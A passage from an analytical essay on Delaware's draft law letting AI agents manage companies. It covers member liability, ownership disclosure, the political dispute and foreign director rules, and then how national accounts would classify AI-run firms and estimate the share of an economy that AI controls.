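- The member used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. "Willful" includes conduct that the person committing the violation should have known was illegal.
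- The member caused or allowed business outside the AIC's stated purpose, and knew or should have known that it was outside.
- The member took out profits knowing that this would leave the AIC short of capital.
- The member's own conduct broke some other law.

The member must also add money whenever the AIC falls below the capital requirement, and creditors can enforce this duty. This could make the member liable for almost all of the AIC's debts. Suppose the kitchenware company from the previous section becomes an AIC with $300,000 of assets, no debts and a required minimum of $100,000. Its agent buys faulty pressure cookers and sells them to a hotel chain, and injured kitchen workers win $5m in damages. The AIC now needs more than $5.1m of assets, so the member has to put in at least $4.8m.

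That would leave the owner with hardly any protection, which is surely not what the drafters want. Another clause protects the member from being held liable for the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", solely for being the member. The two clauses seem to conflict, and unless the drafters fix them, a court will have to decide which one prevails.

The answer may matter less to the kitchen workers than who the member is. If the member is an LLC with $50,000 in the bank and no other assets, they can collect at most $350,000 of their $5m from the two companies, whichever clause prevails. The draft would require an applicant to prove at the start that it had enough capital of its own, but it has no continuing capital test for the member. It allows but does not require an AIC to buy liability insurance. Requiring insurance would help the workers more than imposing a stricter duty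 on a company that can't pay.

### Who stands behind the member

The public could at least find out how many AICs exist, because each one's certificate of formation would have to state that an AI agent manages it. Ordinary company registers don't record whether an AI manages a company. The certificate would also name the member, but the member could be another company.

In the kitchenware example, the founder owns the business, a consultant (the operator) writes the agent's instructions, and a large AI company supplies the model. During the trial, the founder would have to own the AIC through a company.

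| Party | Where the draft requires a record | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's holding company | Certificate of formation | Yes |
| The holding company's human representative | Files of the AIC's registered agent, which receives its legal papers | No |
| The founder | No specific requirement | No |
| The operator | No specific requirement | No |
| The AI agent | Operating agreement, which summarizes its structure, abilities and training | No |
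| The model's supplier | No specific requirement | No |

The representative need not be the founder or operator, and could be an employee or lawyer who knows little about the business. The committee could ask applicants for more names, but the draft exempts the records containing them from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share those records with other regulators and with grand juries. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months after the last trial ends, so competitors, customers and researchers might learn little before then.

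Some secrecy is reasonable, since an application could reveal how a product works. But the name of whoever can change the agent's instructions is much less sensitive, and publishing it would show who controls the company, which the certificate does not.

The draft doesn't fully prevent circular ownership either. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, but its member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and no provision expressly stops the AIC from buying that LLC and so owning its own owner. The committee would presumably reject an application with this structure. But if the AIC bought the LLC later, the AIC's certificate wouldn't need to change, because its member would still be the same LLC.

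### The dispute over the draft

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into Delaware's plan on October 26, 2026. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he asked Delaware Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states do about AI. The title of the committee's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to potential harm and a lack of transparency. Meyer's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter.

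Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the liability shield too generous and poorly justified. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's main drafter, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that the shield is like any LLC's, and that people form LLCs so that they aren't automatically liable for the company's debts.

The comparison leaves out the manager's personal liability. If the human manager of an ordinary LLC defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the manager as well as the company. An AI manager has no money, so an AIC's victims have one fewer party to sue. The draft compensates with its capital rules, but how well they work depends on the minimum capital requirement, which the secretary of state would set later. A minimum of $10,000 would cover little of the cost of a serious injury.

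Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of the AI compliance company Norm Ai, argue that a legal identity gives people harmed by an AI agent someone to sue. They also expect autonomous businesses to move offshore if the United States has no legal form for them. At a subcommittee meeting in June, Callahan said that agents already make transactions without anyone being clearly accountable, and cited Morgan Stanley's decision to give agents access to trading platforms, according to Spotlight Delaware.

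The accountability argument is stronger for an agent that nobody admits to owning than for one that a bank's customer uses, because a customer who authorizes an agent to trade is generally already bound by its trades. The offshore argument has a similar weakness, because an operator who wants to escape the courts won't apply for a supervised trial. Delaware's better argument is that a trial would produce evidence. Legislators would learn more from companies that managed real contracts under inspection, with complete records, than from another theoretical paper.

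The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) criticizes the roles of Norm Ai and the secretary of state. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for companies to take part, and could gain customers if AICs need compliance software. The article Nay wrote with Patibanda-Sanchez discloses both of their positions but does not establish that Norm Ai wrote the bill. Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the trial. Meyer replied "On it!" in April when the billionaire Mark Cuban suggested on X that a state should let people form companies with AI agents.

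Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and run the trial day to day. The governor would appoint four more and already appoints the secretary of state, so together they would account for seven of the ten votes. The chief justice would have another, and might later hear appeals in cases about companies the committee had admitted. Having fewer committee members from the administration and allowing appeals to a court would address much of this criticism.

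Delaware also has a financial interest of the kind that LoPucki described. Company taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". The trial itself would raise very little, since even 20,000 AICs paying the draft's annual tax of $1,000 would bring in $20m, or 1% of that $2 billion. Delaware would gain more by becoming the usual home for AI-run companies, as it already is for big corporations.

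Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. The bill needs votes from three-fifths of all members in each chamber (25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators) because it creates a tax. The trial would start within six months of the bill becoming law.

### Who may be a director elsewhere

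Delaware is proposing a new type of company partly because every director of its existing corporations must be a natural person, which rules out an AI. Other countries differ mainly on whether one company can be a director of another.

| Jurisdiction | Who can hold the post |
|---|---|
| Germany | Only a natural person can be a managing director |
| Australia | Only an individual aged 18 or over can be a director |
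| Japan | A company can't be a director |
| United Kingdom | A company can be a director, but at least one director must be a natural person |
| Hong Kong | Most private companies can have a company as director, but need at least one natural person too |
| France | A company can be president of a simplified joint-stock company |

None of these rules allows software to hold the post directly. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had given a program called VITAL a seat on its board, but the program was legally just a tool that the human directors consulted.

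If France recognized an AIC as a company, the AIC could perhaps become president of a French business, and its AI agent would then indirectly manage that business too. When a company serves as president, French law holds its leaders responsible as if they were president themselves. The leader of an AIC would be software, so there might be nobody to hold responsible. In Britain, the business would still need a human director, although that person could be as passive as the kitchenware founder.

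Proposals to give AI legal status have made little progress abroad. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea again in a 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, without recommending it. The Marshall Islands' 2022 DAO law, like the American DAO laws, recognizes the organization, not the software.

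Some American states have moved to limit AI's legal status instead. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024, a year after passing its DAO law. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Delaware's draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the agent manages an AIC, though it doesn't make the agent an owner. If both bills passed, an AI agent could lawfully manage a company in Delaware but not in Ohio, and courts would have to decide what happens when the Delaware company does business in Ohio.

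## How national accounts would record AI-run firms

Statisticians would record a company managed by an AI agent much as they record any other company. National accounts assign all production and income to institutional units. The United Nations' *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), gives such a unit four features:

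- It can own assets and exchange them with others.
- It can make economic decisions for which it is directly accountable at law.
- It can take on debts and enter into contracts.
- It has a complete set of accounts, or someone could sensibly compile one.

The kitchenware company described earlier has all four attributes of a unit. Its founder owns the shares but ignores the business, and a consultant (the operator) writes the AI agent's instructions. The agent makes the daily economic decisions, but nobody can sue it or collect a debt from it. According to the chapter, units "do not have to be autonomous" but must be accountable for what they do. An agent would therefore come closer to being a unit if a law let it own property and owe money, but not if it only became more independent.

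If the founder traded in his own name instead of through a company, statisticians would normally count the business as part of his household. They would separate the two only if the business had full accounts and behaved like a corporation.

### Why the agent's work appears as profit

National accounts would treat an AI agent that manages a company as software the company owns or a service it buys, depending on the contract. As with any employee AI replaces, the manager's saved pay would become profit, less any fee to a vendor. The accounts would look similar if an owner managed her own company and took no salary, because her work would also appear as profit. A researcher who credited AI with the profits of every company without a paid manager would therefore count the work of many human owners as AI's.

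### Who controls a corporation

National accountants define control as the ability to determine a corporation's general policy, meaning its main financial and operating policies. Running the business from day to day isn't enough. The chapter's example is a company that certifies aircraft as safe. A government can control it by setting its finances and the airworthiness criteria, even if the company's own experts decide whether each plane passes. The kitchenware company's agent is like those experts when it picks a wholesaler. If it also decided what the company should sell and whether to borrow, it would be setting policy, but it still couldn't count as the controller because only an institutional unit can.

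To decide who controls a private company, statisticians mostly look for whoever has more than half of the votes. Here that is the founder, and the operator doesn't appear. Statisticians use a broader test for government control, with eight indicators that include appointing key executives, imposing unusual loan conditions and being a company's only customer. The United Nations accepts that weighing these indicators takes judgment. A similar checklist for private companies might identify the operator.

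When companies own other companies, statisticians determine who has control by tracing voting power up the chain of ownership. The European Union's *Foreign AffiliaTes Statistics (FATS) Recommendations Manual* (2012) shows why multiplying ownership percentages gives the wrong answer. In its example, investor X owns 60% of each of two companies, and each of those owns 30% of company C. Multiplying gives X a 36% stake in C (60% × 30%, twice) and investor Y a 52% stake. But X controls both intermediate companies, which together have 60% of the votes in C, so X controls C.

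The ultimate controlling institutional unit is the one at the top of the chain, which no other unit controls. If the top company is only a mailing address, statisticians look further down for the unit that makes the group's strategic decisions. They check for offices, staff and real business activity, and for signs such as where the board meets. The European Commission, which keeps a register of multinational groups, calls this unit the global decision center. National statistical offices often work together to map a large group, which Eurostat calls European Business Profiling.

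AI agents could make these checks misleading. The European Union manual says that a unit without a substantial physical presence can't make decisions or manage subsidiaries. That was a safe assumption when managing required people. But an agent could run a holding company with no staff, choosing which subsidiaries to expand and replacing their managers. Statisticians who followed the manual would pass over the holding company and might instead name a subsidiary that followed its orders.

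The SNA draft has the same problem. It treats zero employment as "a clear indication" that a unit is not a head office. Statisticians would therefore probably classify an AI-run head office with no employees as a passive holding company and put it in the financial sector, even if all its subsidiaries were manufacturers.

Business registers also leave out some control that comes from contracts. An exclusive supply deal can make one company completely dependent on another, but under the EU guidance, statisticians should not record this as control unless it has a legal basis or other proof. They would probably leave out an AI supplier's influence over its customers for the same reason.

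### A firm with no human owner

Suppose an AI agent runs a company that has no members or shareholders. It sells $2m of goods a year, buys $1.5m of inputs and employs nobody. Ignoring taxes, its value added is $0.5m, and all of that is profit.

Nobody can receive a dividend, so the $0.5m counts as the company's saving. In the SNA, ordinary corporations produce and accumulate assets but do not consume. GDP and national income rise by $0.5m a year, while household income rises only if the company's purchases create extra work for people. If the company saved this much every year for ten years, the country's balance sheet would include $5m of wealth that belonged to no household, government or foreigner.

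The SNA defines a corporation partly by its ability to make a profit for its owners, which this company can't do. It looks more like a non-profit institution, since nobody is entitled to its surplus. Statisticians put non-profits that charge significant prices, such as many private schools, in the same sectors as corporations, so this company would be classified as a non-financial corporation. If it gave most of its products away, it would be classified with charities, in the sector for non-profit institutions serving households. These classifications are inferences from rules written for schools and charities, and "non-profit" would be an odd term for a firm whose agent tries to maximize profit.

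If two companies own each other, tracing ownership leads from one to the other and back without ever reaching a final controller. Statisticians would need a new convention for these cases. A trust is easier to classify. If an agent manages a trust's assets for a single beneficiary who is in the same country and bears all the risks, the assets count as the beneficiary's own.

### Registered in one country and run from another

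An AI-run company can be registered in country A, use servers in country B and take instructions from country C. Suppose it sells $10m of online services. It pays $1m to a data center in B and $0.5m to an operator in C, where its owner also lives. It has no employees and owns no equipment, and the data center and the operator buy nothing from other countries.

A company normally belongs to the economy where it has premises and does business. When it has almost no physical location, statisticians use its place of incorporation. Before taxes, the three countries would record:

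| | A (registration) | B (servers) | C (instructions and owner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product | $8.5m | $1m | $0.5m |
| Gross national income | $0 | $1m | $9m |

Gross national income measures what a country's residents earn, wherever the production takes place. The company's $8.5m profit belongs to the owner in C, whether the company pays it out or reinvests it. Country A would therefore count the AI-run firm in its GDP but gain little from it beyond any tax it collected.

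Statisticians sometimes divide a single business, such as an airline or a pipeline, between countries using measures like wages or tonnage. They can do this if it operates as one indivisible business without separate accounts. This company has clear accounts of its own, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. It also has no wages or tonnage to measure, and dividing it by computing power would put nearly everything in B.

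Publishing two breakdowns would be more useful. The OECD's *Disaggregation by geography and by industry* recommends showing inward foreign investment positions by the immediate investor's country and by the ultimate investor's country. Statisticians could similarly publish one breakdown of AI-run firms by where they are registered and another by where the person who can change the agent's instructions lives.

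### What happened in Ireland

Moving companies and their assets on paper has already distorted GDP. Ireland reported GDP growth of 26% for 2015, mainly because multinationals had moved intellectual property and other assets to their Irish companies. *2025 SNA / BPM7* (Tebrake, 2026), a set of IMF slides, collects reactions to the figure, including a Dublin economist's phrase "Alice in Wonderland economics".

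In an invented example, a country has a GDP of 100. A foreign company moves patents there, and they earn 26 a year. The patents lose 16 in value each year, so the owners' profit after depreciation is 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 126 |
| Gross national income | 100 | 116 |
| National income without the patents' effects | 100 | 100 |

Gross national income excludes the 10 of foreign profit but includes the 16 of depreciation, so it still overstates residents' gains. Ireland's statisticians therefore published a modified version that excludes depreciation on relocated intellectual property, among other adjustments.

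An AI-run company may be even easier to move than a patent portfolio, since it can take its whole management with it. If AI-run firms accounted for 20 of a country's GDP of 100 and all registered abroad, GDP would fall to 80 and the measured AI-controlled share would fall from 20% to zero, even though the same agents might still be serving the same customers from the same servers.

Statisticians already watch for shell companies, which they call special purpose entities. These have at most five employees, little physical presence or production, foreign controllers and mostly foreign business. Many AI-run companies would have most of these features. But a typical shell holds assets for someone who makes the decisions elsewhere, while an AI-run company might choose its own products and suppliers. The UN recommends a separate line for special purpose entities where they are significant. Marking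 the AI-run companies within that line would distinguish them from ordinary shells.

### When AI-run firms trade with each other

Trade between AI-run firms need not add to GDP. Suppose two such firms with different owners sell only to each other. One provides $50m of market research and the other $50m of advertising. Their combined sales and combined inputs are both $100m, so their value added is zero.

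If the two firms instead sell each other two-year software licenses, GDP rises by $100m in the first year, although nobody outside the firms has received anything. This happens because statisticians count long licenses as investment, so neither firm has any intermediate inputs to subtract from its sales. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, rises by $50m in the first year and falls by $50m in the second if the licenses prove useless. An unusually large gap between gross and net figures would therefore be a reason to check what such firms were selling.

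Common ownership can remove the problem, because statisticians combine a firm with its parent if the parent is in the same country, is the firm's only customer, and sets its output and prices. Independent AI-run firms would stay separate, and trade between them could be useful, for instance if one designed a cheaper battery that the other manufactured. Household consumption would then show whether people eventually got any of the benefit.

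### An estimate of the AI-controlled share

Foreign-affiliate statistics suggest a way to estimate AI's control of an economy. Statisticians find each firm's controller, then add up the value added of all the firms with the same kind of controller. For AI, they could give each firm a control score from 0 (people decide) to 1 (AI decides):

AI-controlled share = (value added₁ × score₁ + value added₂ × score₂ + …) ÷ GDP

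In an economy with a GDP of 100, an AI agent runs one firm that contributes 10 of that, but a person can veto the agent's decisions. At a second firm, which contributes 20, AI sets prices and people decide everything else. AI makes no decisions in the rest of the economy.

| What counts as AI control | Score of first firm | Score of second firm | AI-controlled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs the firm and nobody can overrule it | 0 | 0 | 0% |
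| AI runs the firm from day to day | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| AI makes at least one important type of decision | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Partial scores | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10% |

The partial scores could come from this formula:

score = share of important decisions AI makes × share of its bad decisions that people would fail to stop

In the first firm, AI makes all the decisions and people would stop 40% of the bad ones, which gives 1 × 0.6. In the second, prices account for 20% of the money at stake and nobody checks them, which gives 0.2 × 1. The total is 10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2, or 10% of GDP. The day-to-day definition gives the same figure by coincidence.

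Partial scores also count a tenth of the control over a large firm the same as full control over a firm a tenth of its size, even though people could still redirect the large firm. A statistical office should therefore publish how the scores are distributed as well as their weighted total.

The result also depends on whether an agent that runs a parent company is counted as controlling its subsidiaries. Suppose the parent produces 0.1% of GDP and its human-run subsidiaries produce 15%. Classifying each company separately puts the AI-controlled share at 0.1%. Attributing the whole group to its ultimate controller, as foreign-affiliate statistics do, puts it at 15.1%. The higher figure would be misleading if the parent only collected dividends, but the lower one would miss the agent's control if it decided which subsidiaries to close.

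Using GDP as the denominator also makes AI's share look smaller, because GDP includes government services, taxes on products and the estimated rent of people who own their homes. If these made up 35 of the 100, the 30 in the third row would be 46% of the remaining 65. A loss-making AI-run firm can have negative value added, which lowers the total, so statisticians should count such firms too.

### What a survey would have to ask

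Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) identifies foreign-controlled firms with one extra question on three existing business surveys, according to the CSO's *Compiling Foreign Affiliates Statistics (FATS)*. The question asks for the country of the ultimate owner. Because the same surveys collect financial data, the office can add up value added by country of control. An AI supplement could work the same way, but it would need more than one question:

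- In the past year, which decisions on prices, suppliers, hiring, products and borrowing did an AI system make without a person approving each one? How much money did they involve?
- Who can change the system's instructions, and in which country does that person live?
- How often did someone overrule the system or change its goal?
- How long could the firm operate without it, and at what cost?
- Who completed this form?

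The last question matters because an AI-run firm may have nobody else to fill in the survey. Statisticians already have trouble surveying shell companies with no office or employees, and the European Union manual suggests contacting the accountants who prepare the companies' financial reports. For an AI-run firm, statisticians should send the survey to the person who can change the agents' instructions. They could compare a sample of the answers with the agents' logs, because managers may not know how many decisions they have stopped checking.

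Missing answers would be a bigger problem than they are now. When a firm ignores one of the surveys, the CSO can construct a return from its tax records, but those records don't show whether an agent set the prices. The office's separate survey of Irish multinationals had a response rate of 52% for 2022, down from 70–80% in earlier years. If firms producing 52% of value added answered the AI questions, and AI controlled 10% of their value added, the national figure could be anywhere from 5.2% (if AI controlled none of the other firms) to 53.2% (if it controlled all of them). Assuming the other firms are similar gives 10%, but firms that have handed everything to an agent may be the least likely to reply.

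A published range should keep this uncertainty separate from disagreement about definitions. In the example above, the definitions give 0%, 10% or 30% even with perfect data. Under the partial-score method, if the first firm's true score could be 0.2 to 0.8 and the second's 0.1 to 0.3, the range is 4–14%. A single figure of 10% would hide both problems, and a government that used it to tax or regulate firms might realize too late that it had picked one of several definitions.

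At first, confidentiality rules would limit how much detail statistical offices could publish. The CSO withholds a figure if it covers fewer than three firms or one firm accounts for more than 80% of it. While there are few AI-run firms, an office might be able to publish only a national total. Company registers could help if they recorded which firms AI manages, as Delaware's draft law would require.

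### Should AI be a category beside labor and capital?

Kulveit and colleagues want statistics to record AI separately from labor and capital, because national accounts now count most of the income from AI's work as capital income. If labor's share of income fell by 20 percentage points, a separate category might show that 15 of those points went to AI and 5 to landlords and other owners.

Korinek and McKelvey also see a problem with the existing categories, because they expect the line between "capital being used up" and "an agent producing output" to blur as AI improves. But they propose their AI GDP as a supplement to the standard accounts. Changing the standard accounts can be slow. They note that statisticians took decades to start counting research as investment after this was first proposed.

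The first argument against a new category in the core accounts is that AI receives no income. Wages go to employees, profits to owners and taxes to governments, so statisticians would have to take any "income" they assigned to AI out of someone else's. Highfill and colleagues consider AI's gains inseparable from the rest of a firm's surplus, and they don't regard AI as a separate type of asset.

Statisticians could estimate the AI part, but the method might fail in ordinary circumstances. In the hypothetical firm from the first section, agents raise profit by $2.7m compared with using people for all the work. Suppose statisticians count that $2.7m as AI's income, and competition then cuts the firm's revenue from $10m to $8m.

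| | Revenue of $10m | Revenue of $8m |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | $2m | $2m |
| AI | $2.7m | $2.7m |
| Other capital | $1.3m | −$0.7m |
| Value added | $6m | $4m |

In the second column, the accounts would show the firm's other capital earning a negative return, although the firm makes a profit of $2m. Valuing AI at the $0.3m that the firm pays for it avoids this, but that money is the vendor's revenue and isn't part of the firm's value added, so AI's income in the firm would be zero. Countries might choose different methods, and their labor and capital shares would then no longer be comparable with each other or with earlier years.

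Supporters can reply that the accounts already have a category, "mixed income", for earnings such as a self-employed plumber's, which are part pay and part profit in proportions nobody can separate. But the plumber receives the money, so the total is clear, whereas AI's income would have no such total to check against.

A supplementary table seems the better place to record AI's contribution. Productivity statistics already divide the services of capital among types such as computers and buildings, without changing anyone's recorded income. AI could be added as another type, using the separate figures for AI software that the UN encourages countries to report. Economists could then try several valuations and revise them without changing GDP.

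National accounts need to record AI control separately from AI work, because AI can do most of a firm's work without controlling it, or control a firm where people do the work. The standard table in the System of National Accounts (SNA) already separates government-controlled, domestic private and foreign-controlled corporations. Adding a line for AI-controlled corporations would show their value added, investment and debts without changing any existing total.

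The core accounts would need to change if a law allowed AI agents to own assets and owe debts. An agent could then become an institutional unit and receive income in its own right. Statisticians would have to decide whether to count the electricity it bought for its own purposes as an input to production or as consumption, which the accounts currently record only for people and the institutions that serve them.
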